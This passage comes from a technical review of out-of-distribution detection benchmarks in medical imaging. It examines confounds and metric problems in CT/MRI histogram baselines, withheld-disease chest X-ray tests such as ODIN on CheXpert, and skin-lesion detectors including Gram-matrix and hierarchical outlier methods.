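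The reimplementation may also not be a fair substitute for the original, because challenge entrants train on normal scans, while these networks trained on scans of patients with nodules or tumours. Results also varied between the group's own papers, so a poor result for one implementation is weak evidence against a method. On the same three real MRI collections, the challenge approach's average AUROC fell from 0.98 in 2022 to 0.85 in 2023, while G-ODIN's AUROC range rose from 0.10–0.19 to 0.96–1.00. Such a large change suggests that the earlier version of G-ODIN ranked scans in the wrong direction, since reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90.

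Training on pasted patches teaches a network to find regions that do not fit their surroundings. A scan from an unfamiliar scanner may have no such region, because every part of it differs in the same way. That kind of shift matters to a hospital that wants to protect a task model, but a radiology department looking for overlooked lesions might prefer a detector that ignores it.

### What does a near-perfect histogram recognise?

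Critics say a test set should not reward trivial features, and their own real scans should meet the same standard. A lesion that fills 1% of a scan can change at most 1% of the voxel counts in an intensity histogram, and the histogram doesn't show where the change is. An AUROC of 0.99 for COVID-19, or for a different form of lung cancer, is hard to explain by disease alone.

AUROC on CT also fell between 2022 and 2023 for the Mahalanobis version of the histogram. It dropped from 0.994 to 0.73 on the Cancer500 scans, from 0.994 to 0.85 on abdominal scans, and from at least 0.996 to 0.83 on COVID-19 scans. Only the head scans stayed at 1.0. The 2023 paper does not discuss the drop.

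One likely cause is principal component analysis, which the 2023 version added. It keeps the directions that account for 99.99% of the variation among training histograms and discards the rest. The Mahalanobis distance gives enormous weight to directions with almost no variation, and histograms always have at least one such direction because their bins must add up to 100%. The problem was worse for the MRI model, which had only about 159 training scans for 150 bins. If discarding 0.01% of the variation removed most of the CT performance, the original detector had been relying on tiny regularities in how the training scans were stored or resampled. Other changes must have contributed, because the nearest-histogram version hardly depends on low-variation directions, yet its average performance also fell, from 0.93 to 0.88.

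The artificial sets of 2022 support the same conclusion. One of the six alterations shuffled voxels within a region, which by itself does not change the histogram. If a sixth of the altered scans were of this kind and the detector could only guess on them, its AUROC could be at most about 0.92. Frolova and colleagues report 0.996 for CT and 0.995 for MRI, so something besides the shuffle must have changed the histograms. Resampling after the shuffle would change them, because it averages neighbouring voxels.

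Histograms carry information about a scan's source. The CC359 collection contains healthy brains from six combinations of scanner maker and protocol, and a standard classifier told these apart from the histograms with 98.9% accuracy. Another identified whether a CT patient had received contrast agent with 87% accuracy. Processing also affects the histogram. Huijben and colleagues noticed the same spike in the histogram of every MOOD brain scan and traced it to the border of the mask that the organisers had used to cut out the brain. Scans prepared with different software would lack that spike, whether or not the patient was healthy.

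The benchmark's labels can hide such differences. The "healthy" MRI set differs from the training set in scanner and protocol, and its patients received no contrast agent. The researchers limited the glioblastoma comparison to the same scanner model and type of MRI, but the histogram still scored 1.0. The tumour might contribute to that score, but so might any difference in how the two collections' files were prepared. Frolova and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and call for a benchmark that varies one source of difference at a time.

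A partial control is to test on scans from the new source that lack the new disease. If a detector flags those as well, it isn't responding to the disease. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) allows this comparison because it includes COVID-negative chest scans from the MIDRC project among its near-OOD sets. On those scans, two popular refinements lowered the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector. Capping large feature values lowered it by about 4 points, and removing small ones lowered it by about 8. The brain MRI benchmark of Frotscher and colleagues includes a separate group of healthy people and measures the effects of scanner, age and sex.

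Recognising a scan's source can be useful, because a safety check should flag an unfamiliar scanner if the task model fails on its images. In the revised benchmark, however, the nearest-histogram method's alarms did not match the task model's failures. It flagged every MRI scan from a new scanner, although the task model's Dice score fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. On CT scans from new scanners, the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, but the method missed 88% of the scans.

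Performance drop only partly corrects for this. It counts a rejected scan as zero loss, so a detector that rejects every scan from the new MRI scanner gets a perfect 0.00, while using no detector loses only 0.03. To avoid that loss, the hospital would have to outline all 105 tumours by hand. Across the MRI sets, the entropy detector had the best performance drop, −0.01, despite an average AUROC of 0.47. It gives the lowest possible score to any scan in which the task model outlines nothing, so it accepts those scans. Outlining nothing is correct for a healthy brain, but AUROC still counts each of these accepted scans as a miss.

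## Chest X-rays: comparisons with withheld views and diseases

Most of the OOD scans in the CT and MRI retests came from different collections than the training scans, so a detector could do well just by recognising the source. Chest X-ray collections are large enough to avoid this problem. Researchers can leave a few diseases out of the training data and treat X-rays of those diseases, from the same collection, as OOD. When Cao and colleagues did this in 2020, none of their detectors was significantly more accurate than chance. A 2021 study of a different collection found that one detector, ODIN, did much better. Newer comparisons mostly test other kinds of shift, so they do little to settle the disagreement.

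### Four image types and a rule for tuning

Cao and colleagues trained a separate task model for each of four image types and tested each model on up to three use-cases. The NIH collection comes from a research hospital in the United States, and PadChest from Spain.

| Training images and task | Use-case 1: unrelated inputs | Use-case 2: incorrectly prepared inputs | Use-case 3: unseen diseases |
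|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays (NIH), ten findings | Photographs, symbols, noise, X-rays of limbs | Lateral, front-to-back, horizontal and children's films (PadChest) | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, pneumothorax (NIH) |
| Lateral chest X-rays (PadChest), the same ten findings | As above | Frontal and children's films (PadChest) | The same four findings (PadChest) |
| Retinal photographs, diabetic retinopathy | Photographs, symbols, noise | Bad or outlying retinal images (DRIMDB) | Glaucoma images (RIGA) |
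| Lymph-node histology, cancerous tissue | Photographs, symbols, noise, malaria blood smears | Slides from two other collections (ANHIR and IDC) | None |

This makes 11 tests. Each has equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Cao and colleagues tuned each detector on some OOD sets and tested it on others, because a developer cannot foresee every kind of outlier that will turn up in use. For unrelated inputs to the chest models, they drew three of 14 image groups at random in each trial for tuning and tested on the other 11. For views and diseases, they used each OOD set in turn for tuning. For example, they tuned a detector on enlarged hearts and tested it on nodules, masses and pneumothorax. For the retinal tests, they list only one collection each for incorrectly prepared inputs and unseen diseases, so the tuning and test images in each case presumably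 came from the same collection.

The detectors fell into three groups. A nearest-neighbour baseline compared raw pixels. Other detectors, including the softmax baseline, ODIN, two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, and the binary classifier, used the task model's outputs or features. The remaining detectors needed an extra network, usually an autoencoder.

To save computation, Cao and colleagues shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels before giving it to an autoencoder. On a film 40 cm wide, each of those pixels covers about 6 mm, so a small nodule nearly disappears. The autoencoders' low scores are therefore weak evidence against reconstruction as a method, especially for small lesions.

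### A clear ranking that hides a failure

Averaged over all the tests, the binary classifier had the highest accuracy and the largest area under the precision-recall curve, with the Mahalanobis distance close behind. The three best detectors that used the task model were more accurate than every detector with an extra network, except on retinal images. Cao and colleagues recommend the binary classifier as the default for medical images, partly because it is simple. Both versions of the Mahalanobis distance took much longer to set up and run than the other detectors that used the task model. A nearest-neighbour detector best balanced speed and accuracy, but a hospital would have to store training images alongside it, which may be a privacy problem.

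The best methods were almost the opposite of those in an earlier benchmark on ordinary photographs by Shafaei and colleagues. Cao and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in the images and tasks, because both teams used the same code for the methods they shared and Cao's team searched extensively for good settings.

Performance varied widely between use-cases, which the average does not show. Many detectors coped adequately with unrelated and incorrectly prepared inputs on the X-ray and retinal tests. On withheld chest diseases, no detector was significantly better than chance across the repeated trials, on either frontal or lateral X-rays. The binary classifier therefore ranked first because of its results on the easier tests. When Cao and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's codes in two dimensions, unrelated images and wrong views formed separate groups, while the withheld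 diseases were mixed in with the ID X-rays.

Some of the success on wrong views may also come from differences between hospitals. In the frontal evaluation, the ID films came from the NIH and the wrong views from PadChest, so the hospital changed along with the view. One of the wrong views, front-to-back, was already present in the NIH collection. Cao and colleagues describe the NIH films as back-to-front, meaning the beam enters through the patient's back, but *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) found two large clusters in the collection, one for each direction of the beam. A detector that flagged PadChest's front-to-back films may therefore have been responding to the hospital. The lateral evaluation is a cleaner test of view, because all its chest films came from PadChest.

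The same UMAP study found 92 lateral films in the NIH collection, which is supposed to contain only frontal ones. They make up less than 0.1% of its 112,120 images, too few to change an AUROC noticeably. They could still cause a nearest-neighbour detector to miss other lateral films, since a few in its reference set might be enough to make the distance to those films small.

### What a detector learns from example outliers

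The binary classifier benefits more from example outliers than most other detectors do. It uses them to learn a weight for every feature, while the softmax baseline uses them only to set a threshold. Cao and colleagues suspect the classifier did so well because they gave it three varied outlier sets instead of one. A boundary that separates chest X-rays from photographs, handwriting and hand X-rays at once is more likely to also exclude a fourth kind of image.

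The four best detectors were also tested with fewer outlier sets on unrelated inputs to the frontal X-ray model. The gap between them closed quickly as the number of sets grew, so the margins at the top of the ranking depend partly on how many kinds of outlier a developer can collect.

Extra variety helps less if the examples have little in common with the images the detector must catch. In the comparison with withheld diseases, the binary classifier was tuned with examples of only one disease. Features that distinguish an enlarged heart are of little use for detecting a nodule, so the classifier's failure on withheld diseases isn't surprising.

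Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, measured how much the choice of outliers matters. They trained a common chest X-ray classifier on the NIH films and tested it on X-rays of other body parts. Their method, in-distribution voting, adds outliers to the training set and trains the classifier to mark every class absent for them. Healthy chests are still positive for one class, "no finding". The detector flags a new image only if no class exceeds its threshold. The table gives AUROC.

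| Detector | Outliers used in training | Mixed body parts (IRMA) | Arms and hands (MURA) | Children's hands (Bone Age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 1,544 IRMA X-rays and 1,544 photographs | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Voting | 3,088 IRMA X-rays | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Voting | 3,088 photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Mahalanobis | None | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Energy | None | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 |
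| Largest logit | None | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Self-supervised training | None | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.439 |

When Wollek and colleagues used all 8,179 available children's hand X-rays as training outliers, the detector recognised other children's hands perfectly but scored only 0.71 on the mixed body parts. It had learned to recognise hands more than non-chest images in general. Training on photographs generalised better because they are more varied, although hospitals would not send photographs to an X-ray classifier.

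Adding many more outliers also worsened the classifier's performance on chest findings. With 217,818 photographs, far more than the number of chest films in training, voting reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 on all three sets, but the classifier's mean AUROC for chest findings fell from 0.830 to 0.802. With 3,088 outliers of any kind, that mean stayed within 0.006 of its original value.

The Mahalanobis distance needs no outliers to estimate its class means or covariance, and it beat voting trained on the same small number of photographs. A hospital worried mainly about misfiled X-rays could therefore get most of the benefit without collecting outliers.

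### When the examples include the withheld diseases

Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, trained their detectors on examples of the same diseases used to test them. They used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. They trained their classifier on consolidation, pleural effusion, enlarged heart and "no disease", and withheld six other findings. The classifier still detected the familiar diseases when a withheld one appeared alongside them. When a withheld disease appeared alone, the classifier tended to label the X-ray "no disease", a dangerous error if the tool is used to set the order in which a doctor reads films.

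Shi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to detect any withheld disease, using 200 labelled studies, and tested them on 500 others. Averaged over four task models, the AUROC was 0.873 with features from just before the output, 0.860 with the outputs themselves, and 0.851 with heat maps of the regions that influenced the prediction. The design is similar to Cao and colleagues' binary classifier, except that Shi and colleagues used the same six diseases for tuning and testing. That difference probably explains much of the gap between their AUROC of 0.873 and Cao and colleagues' result, which was no better than chance.

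The score of 0.873 is a doubtful measure of the ability to detect unfamiliar diseases. The best features (0.879) came from a task model trained only to tell diseased films from healthy ones. Features from the model that had never seen the withheld diseases scored almost as high (0.870). A detector could therefore do well by giving high scores to any film that looks diseased, particularly if patients with a withheld disease often have a familiar one too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between diseases may affect their results.

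### ODIN leads on CheXpert

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also withheld diseases from CheXpert, but describe no tuning on films of those diseases. They created two settings:

- In setting 1, the task model distinguishes enlarged heart from pneumothorax, and films with fractures are OOD. The test has 4,300 ID and 7,200 OOD images.
- In setting 2, the task model distinguishes lung opacity from pleural effusion, and films with fractures or pneumonia are OOD. The test has 6,000 ID and 8,100 OOD images.

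They kept only X-rays whose ID and OOD labels did not overlap. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on a standard test with ordinary pictures, with small photographs as ID and house numbers as OOD. All figures are AUROC, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | House numbers | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ensemble | 0.987 | 0.596 | 0.537 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
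| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |
| Ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |

Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.696 and 0.519 on the X-rays.

The order changed considerably, with the two Mahalanobis detectors leading on house numbers but coming last in setting 1. Of the ten pairs formed by the five detectors in the table, only four have the same order on house numbers as in setting 1, while seven have the same order on house numbers as in setting 2. Only five pairs have the same order in both X-ray settings, which is the average for unrelated rankings. Apart from ODIN's lead, the ranking in one withheld-disease test on CheXpert was thus a poor guide to the ranking in another.

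In setting 2, the softmax baseline and the ensemble both scored below 0.5. The task model was more confident about diseases missing from its training data than about those it was trained on. The ensemble averages several such models, which cannot correct this error if they all share it.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance fell and ODIN did not

Berger and colleagues first suspected that their Mahalanobis detector used too many features on the X-rays, where its layer had 401,408 activations, about ten times as many as on the photographs. But reducing the layer to 25,088 activations, fewer than had worked on the photographs, lowered the AUROC from about 0.60 to between 0.55 and 0.56. The number of features is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low AUROC.

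A two-dimensional plot of the features suggested another explanation. The ten classes of photograph formed distinct clusters, and the images of house numbers lay apart from them. The two X-ray classes were less distinct, and the fracture X-rays overlapped both. If images of a withheld disease have features that fall among those of the training images, their distance to the nearest class mean is small, however well the detector estimates the training distribution.

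ODIN combines a small change to the input with a higher softmax temperature, and its advantage on the X-rays came entirely from the change to the input. In setting 1, the input change alone scored 0.841, the same as full ODIN, and temperature alone scored 0.678, the same as the baseline. The mathematics accounts for the second result. When a task model has only two classes, its top probability is:

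max p = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂| / T))

The maximum softmax probability rises with the gap between the two logits at any temperature T. Changing T changes all the scores but not the order of the films, so AUROC should stay the same. In setting 2, temperature alone gave an AUROC of 0.444, against 0.458 for the baseline. This small difference must have some other cause, perhaps numerical rounding.

Temperature can still matter in practice. After the input change, nearly every film in setting 1 had a confidence close to 1, which left a very narrow range for a threshold. A temperature of 5 spread the scores out and made them reasonably calibrated, while 1,000, which is commonly used for photographs, made the model underconfident.

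### Can the two results on withheld diseases both be right?

Cao and colleagues also tested ODIN, tuned it with examples of one withheld disease, and found no results significantly better than chance. The disagreement may come partly from the metric, since accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. If a threshold set on films of enlarged hearts is too high for films of nodules, the detector accepts nearly every film and its accuracy is about 50%, even if it ranks the nodule films correctly.

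The task models also differed. The CheXpert model had to choose between two diseases that never appeared together in its X-rays, while the other model predicted ten findings, which can occur in the same patient. ODIN was designed for mutually exclusive classes, so it suits the CheXpert settings better than it suits a typical hospital classifier.

The CheXpert labels are another reason for caution. Pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity in the lung, and Shi and colleagues left out both labels because one is a subtype of the other. Setting 2, however, uses lung opacity as a training class and pneumonia as OOD. Choosing films with only one of the labels removes the overlap between the labels, but the films may still look very similar. Oddly, ODIN scored higher on this test than on the apparently easier one with fractures alone.

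Differences other than disease might explain ODIN's scores of 0.84 and 0.86. Patients with fractures may differ in age, position or medical equipment from those with fluid around the lungs, and Berger and colleagues do not report matching them on any of these. Experiments that isolate one visible feature, such as a pacemaker, control for this much better. The scores show that ODIN can separate these groups of films, but not that it can detect an unfamiliar disease.

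The results for the Mahalanobis distance are easier to reconcile. It scored at least 0.97 when Wollek and colleagues sent X-rays of other body parts to a chest model, and below 0.60 when Berger and colleagues withheld a disease. A chest with a broken rib lies much closer to other chests in feature space than a hand does. The two teams' use of different network layers may have contributed to the gap, but Cao and colleagues also found that detectors that work on unrelated inputs can fail on unseen diseases.

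### Pretrained features and newer tests

Many recent detectors use features from foundation models, large networks trained on broad image collections. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) compared nine detectors on the unaltered features of such a network, with adult chest X-rays as ID and children's as OOD. The softmax baseline and ODIN both had an AUROC of 0.716, so ODIN did not have the large lead it had on CheXpert. ViM, which combines logits with features, scored 0.593. The six detectors that used only the features scored between 0.906 and 0.940.

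The paper's own detector, MaRS, scored highest. It reconstructs each image's feature vector with a small autoencoder, then scores the difference between the original and the reconstruction by its Mahalanobis distance. Using the squared length of that difference instead gave 0.927, so accounting for the covariance added little on this test. An improved Mahalanobis detector scored 0.931. Reconstructing features was competitive here, although reconstructing tiny images had trailed in the 2020 benchmark. This supports the suspicion that image size had held reconstruction back, though the task was different.

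The test is an imperfect measure of sensitivity to a change of patient group, because the adult and children's films came from separate collections and may differ in scanner, exposure and file preparation as well as age. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) has the same weakness, since it pairs adult films from the NIH with a separate collection of children's films. Di Salvo and colleagues did not test withheld diseases on chest X-rays.

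The largest recent test with withheld chest findings, described in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), poses a different problem because entrants knew the names of the six findings for which they had no training labels. They used vision-language models, which compare an image with a written description (a later section covers benchmarks of such models). The winning entry had a mean AP of 0.432 and a mean AUROC of 0.807. The second and fourth columns below are the published counts and scores, and the third is calculated from the counts.

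| Withheld finding | Films with it, of 384 | Chance AP | Winner's AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 273 | 0.71 | 0.878 |
| Bulla (air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.640 |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 25 | 0.07 | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 14 | 0.04 | 0.127 |
| Infarction | 3 | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| Mean | | 0.17 | 0.432 |

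The winner was far above chance for bulla and goitre. Scoliosis had the highest AP, but also by far the highest chance level. The third-placed entry had a mean AP of 0.224, not much better than random scoring.

These results are weak evidence about OOD detection because every test film contained at least one of the six findings. Entrants had to decide which findings a film showed, whereas an OOD detector has to separate such films from ordinary ones without being given the findings in advance. The findings may also not have been entirely new to the models. The winner's model was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays with written reports. The challenge barred training on labels for the six findings, but some of the MIMIC-CXR reports probably mention scoliosis or goitre.

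Comparing editions of the challenge does not show progress either, because their lists of withheld findings differ. Dong and colleagues write that they kept the previous edition's five findings and added goitre, but only bulla, osteopenia and scoliosis appear under the same name in both editions. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) lists cardiomyopathy and hilum where the 2026 edition has adenopathy and infarction.

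No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Cao and colleagues' withheld-disease test with foundation-model features, so there is no good evidence that unseen chest diseases have become easier to flag. The closest recent design is in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which tests a pneumonia-type classifier on X-rays with other chest findings. Those X-rays come from the NIH collection, which the paper treats as an external source, so they again differ from the training images in both disease and source.

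*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (October 2026) avoids the question of what counts as unfamiliar. It groups films by their frequency content and measures how much the task model's AUROC on the flagged films differs from its AUROC on the whole test set. The average difference was 0.103, compared with 0.077 and 0.053 for two existing detectors, one of them the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. The average uses absolute differences, so it also rises when the flagged films are ones the task model handles unusually well, whereas a hospital would care only about films on which the model does worse.

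## Skin images: comparisons with withheld diagnoses

Researchers had to remove diseases from the training data to test chest X-ray detectors on unseen diseases. Skin collections provide such a test more naturally, because a few diagnoses are common and many are rare. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020), clinicians have identified a few thousand skin diseases, while a typical public collection covers about eight. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) counted 225 conditions in 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii. The 26 most common conditions made up 78% of the cases, and some of the others appeared only once. Developers can't train a classifier to recognize a condition from one case, so any skin classifier will be used on images of conditions for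 which it has no label.

Skin images also come in two kinds. Some are taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that cuts out surface reflections, and show a single lesion close up in even light. Others are ordinary photographs, which vary in lighting, distance and background. The same diagnosis can appear in both kinds, so researchers can test one classifier on a change of camera and on a change of disease.

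### The unknown category in the 2019 ISIC challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs public contests in skin cancer diagnosis. In 2019 it gave entrants 25,331 dermoscopic images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included a ninth category that was absent from training. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) describe this category as mostly scars and benign inflammatory conditions, a group that includes eczema and psoriasis.

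The 64 teams tried several ways to identify images in the ninth category. The winning team collected pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, and trained on them. Others used an eight-class model and identified these images by its rejection of all eight diagnoses or by the entropy of its predictions. None of these approaches worked well. Dermatologists recognised 26% of the images they saw whose diagnoses had been withheld from training, while the algorithms averaged 6% and the three best-ranked algorithms only 1%.

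The top 25 algorithms correctly labeled an average of 11% of images with withheld diagnoses as "not trained", which Combalia and colleagues compare with the one-in-nine chance of guessing the category. This comparison is slightly harsh, because the algorithms applied that label to only 2% of moles and 8% of squamous cell carcinomas, the lowest and highest rates among the eight trained diagnoses. They therefore used the label more often for withheld diagnoses than for trained ones, but still far too rarely.

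These mistakes would have had consequences in a clinic. The top 25 algorithms classified 47% of the images from categories missing from their training data as malignant, most often as basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many scars and inflamed patches. They also classified 31% of normal variants, such as harmless dark patches, as melanoma.

The scoring gave teams little reason to get better at recognising the untrained images. ISIC ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average share of images recognised in each of the nine categories. A detector that recognised an extra 20% of the untrained images but lowered recognition of each of the eight trained diagnoses by 3 points would gain 20/9, or 2.2 points, and lose 24/9, or 2.7, so the entry would drop in the ranking. The winner scored 63.6% while recognising 1.6% of the untrained images. An entry with an explicit OOD detector came 25th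 on ISIC's published leaderboard, with 50.5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) cites another team's finding that detecting outliers lowered balanced accuracy on this test. The contest is therefore good evidence that classifiers don't flag unknown diagnoses by themselves, but weaker evidence about what a dedicated detector could do.

### A score built from pairs of feature maps

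In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers* (2020), Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues tested dedicated detectors on classifiers trained with the ISIC 2019 images. The detectors were ODIN, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, the Gram-matrix detector from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), and Gram-OOD*, their own adaptation of that detector. Two of the team, Sastry and Oore, had invented the Gram-matrix detector.

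The Gram-matrix detector belongs to the feature-based family, but it checks ranges instead of measuring distances to training images. Each layer of a network produces a set of feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position in the image. If the rows of a matrix F hold the maps of layer l, the Gram matrix is:

G = F · Fᵀ

Each entry of G is computed by multiplying two maps position by position and adding the results, so it is large when two patterns appear strongly in the same places. For example, if one map reads (1, 0, 2, 0) and another (1, 0, 1, 3), their entry is 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. Higher-order versions first raise the activations to a power, which gives strong responses more weight.

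For each class, the detector stores the smallest value λ and the largest value Λ that each entry g takes on the training images. A new image is penalised only for entries outside that range:

- δ = 0 if g lies between λ and Λ
- δ = (λ − g) / |λ| if g is below λ
- δ = (g − Λ) / |Λ| if g is above Λ

If the entry in the example ranged from 1 to 2 during training, a value of 3 gives a deviation of (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The OOD score adds up the deviations of all layers, after dividing each layer's total by its average on ID validation images:

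s(x) = Σₗ δₗ(x) / E[δₗ]

The score needs no OOD images for tuning and works with any trained network. Gram-OOD* first rescales the Gram values in each layer to the range 0 to 1, so that no layer dominates because of its scale. It can also skip the higher-order matrices and use only the activation layers, which makes it faster. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) later combined this adapted score with a correction to the network's penultimate-layer activations.

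### Six foreign image sets and the ISIC unknowns

Pacheco and colleagues used six OOD sets and four classifier networks. The table gives the share of OOD images detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of the ISIC images, averaged here over the four networks. The results in their conference slides leave out ODIN. The table's descriptions of the sets are based on their names, and the B-box sets appear to be lesion images with a black box over them.

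| OOD set | Mahalanobis | Gram-matrix | Gram-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm-Skin (dermoscopic views of skin) | 37% | 75% | 75% |
| Clin-Skin (ordinary photographs of skin) | 70% | 82% | 83% |
| B-box | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| B-box-70 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| NCT (bowel tissue under a microscope) | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Gram-OOD* was best or level with the best on every set. The Mahalanobis detector was competitive on everyday photographs, beating both Gram detectors on two of the four networks, but it caught only half as many images as they did on Derm-Skin. Testing only on everyday photographs would not have shown the largest difference between the detectors.

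The team also tested the ISIC 2019 unknown category, which they call the realistic experiment. The average AUROC was 0.54 for Mahalanobis, 0.68 for the original Gram detector and 0.70 for Gram-OOD*. These figures are not directly comparable with the table, which uses a different metric. As a rough conversion, if the scores of known and unknown lesions followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.70 would mean catching about 18% of the unknown lesions at the table's threshold, compared with the 75% that Gram-OOD* caught on the hardest of the six foreign sets.

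Differences between image sources may have helped the detectors slightly. In the breakdown by Combalia and colleagues, all the test images with untrained diagnoses come from Barcelona, while those with trained diagnoses come from both Barcelona and Vienna. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 58.8% on Barcelona images and 82.0% on Vienna images, which suggests that the two sources differ.

### Training on some rare conditions to find others

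Guha Roy and colleagues used photographs, one to six per case, which medical assistants had taken with consumer cameras. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as ID. They divided the other 199 conditions into three groups: 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing. The groups had similar mixes of medical risk and skin type. All the cases came from one collection, so detectors gained much less from recognising an image's source than in most of the earlier benchmarks.

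Their method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives the classifier one output for each of the 68 rare training conditions, alongside the 26 for common ones. The OOD score is the total probability of the rare outputs:

s(x) = Σ p_c(x), over the 68 rare training conditions c

No test image shows any of those 68 conditions. The hope is that an unfamiliar condition will still receive more probability from the rare group than from the common one. The training loss encourages this with a second term:

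L = −log p_y(x) − λ · log P(x)

Here y is the correct condition and P(x) is the total probability the network gives to y's group, rare or common. Suppose a training case has a rare condition and the network gives that condition a probability of 0.2. The first term is 1.61 however the remaining 0.8 is distributed. If all of it goes to other rare conditions, P(x) is 1 and the second term is 0. If it all goes to common conditions, P(x) is 0.2, and with λ = 0.1 the second term adds 0.16. The loss is therefore lower when the network confuses two rare conditions than when it mistakes a rare condition for a common one.

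The table compares this method with simpler ones on the same network, averaged over five training runs.

| Detector | Trained on rare conditions | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | No | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure (trains for an even spread of probability on rare cases) | Yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One shared "reject" class | Yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
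| One class per rare condition (λ = 0) | Yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss (λ = 0.1) | Yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Hierarchical loss (λ = 1) | Yes | 0.713 | 50.5% |

Most of the gain over the shared reject class came from giving each rare condition its own class. The hierarchical term added 0.011, about as much as results varied between runs, but it also cut the false-positive rate at 95% TPR from 72.9% to 65.9%. When that term was weighted too heavily, the network learned the individual diagnoses less well, and both measures worsened.

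Guha Roy and colleagues attribute the weak Mahalanobis result to common conditions having too few cases to fit a Gaussian in 512 dimensions. Too few cases would explain poor estimates of the class means, or of a separate covariance for each class. The explanation is less convincing for Lee and colleagues' version of the method, which estimates a single covariance matrix from all the classes together.

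### What known outliers do to the ranking

The comparison is uneven because the two detectors at the top of the table had no rare conditions in training, while the others had 1,111 labelled cases of them. The ranking therefore reflects both how well a detector recognises an unfamiliar condition and how well it generalises from the rare conditions in its training data to new ones.

The hierarchical loss worked better with more rare conditions in training. With 17, it reached an AUROC of 0.731, only 0.010 above the softmax baseline. It reached 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. With 17 conditions, it also scored lower than the shared reject class did with 68, so a clinic with few labelled rare cases can't assume that the ranking in the table applies to it. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect more conditions to help further, but the gains shrank from 0.043 to 0.013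 to 0.007.

The design is realistic in that a large dermatology service accumulates rare cases and has good reason to use them. It may understate the detector's performance in practice, since some patients' rare conditions will be among the known ones. But the images of known and unknown conditions come from the same clinics and cameras, so the test does not show whether the detector would work elsewhere.

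Ensembling improved every method. Averaging five networks trained with the hierarchical loss raised AUROC from 0.794 to 0.816, and averaging five with a shared reject class raised it from 0.756 to 0.778. The team then searched for the best five-network ensemble from a pool of 40 networks that differed in pretraining and loss, judging each combination on the tuning set. The selected ensemble had three networks pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs and two pretrained on unlabelled skin images. It reached an AUROC of 0.830, with a false-positive rate of 61.4% at 95% TPR.

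This ensemble did best on conditions that can cause death or permanent harm if untreated (0.892), although the test had only 64 such cases. The team counted a wrong diagnosis as twice as bad as an unnecessary referral. By that weighting, the best threshold caught 92% of the rare cases. But rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases, compared with 22% of the whole collection. With fewer rare cases, the best threshold would probably flag fewer images.

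### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Di Salvo and colleagues repeated the withheld-diagnosis test with features from a large pretrained network. Their ID images were dermoscopic views of non-melanocytic lesions, and the withheld group was melanocytic lesions, which are moles and melanomas. All nine detectors had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.59, with the softmax baseline lowest and MaRS highest, so even MaRS would have given little warning of a melanoma. On children's chest X-rays, MaRS had scored 0.94 with features from the same network. The small skin training set of 1,535 images may explain some of that gap.

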